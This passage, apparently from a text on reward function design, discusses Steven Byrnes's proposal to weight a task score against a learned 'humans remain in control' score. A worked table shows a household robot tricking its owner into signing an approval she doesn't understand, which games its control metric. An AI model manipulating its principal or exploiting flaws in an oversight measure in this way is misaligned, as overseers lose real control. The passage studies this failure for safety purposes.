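Steven Byrnes made a suggestion in 2021, reprinted in *Reward Function Design*, that lets the agent keep its task. In the example, the task is to make paperclips. The agent estimates how well each plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two scores, for example as a weighted average, and chooses a plan that does well on both.

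The control score applies to the whole course of the plan, because an agent that checked only whether people were in control at the end could take control from them now and give it back much later. Byrnes still expects powerful agents to have preferences about the distant future, and his proposal adds another preference to those.

Harms's warning about mixed goals applies here, because a large enough gain in paperclips can outweigh a loss of control. An order of priority like Nayebi's would prevent that trade, but "the humans will remain in control" is also a concept that the agent has to learn from examples. Suppose a household robot scores three plans from 0 to 10:

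| Plan | Tidiness | Control, as the robot scores it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner before each change | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Lock her out until the house is tidy | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Get her to sign a permanent approval that she doesn't understand | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The control score stops the robot from locking its owner out, but the robot chooses the plan with the approval form. The owner would give that plan a 2 for control if she understood it. The robot's examples of people in control probably included many with signatures, but few in which the signature meant nothing.

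Putting control first would make the robot ask before each change, because 9 is higher than 8. But if the robot kept searching, it might find a plan that its learned concept wrongly rated 10, and it would then choose that plan even if the plan achieved little else. The same could happen with Nayebi's deference term if the agent had to learn what counts as approval.
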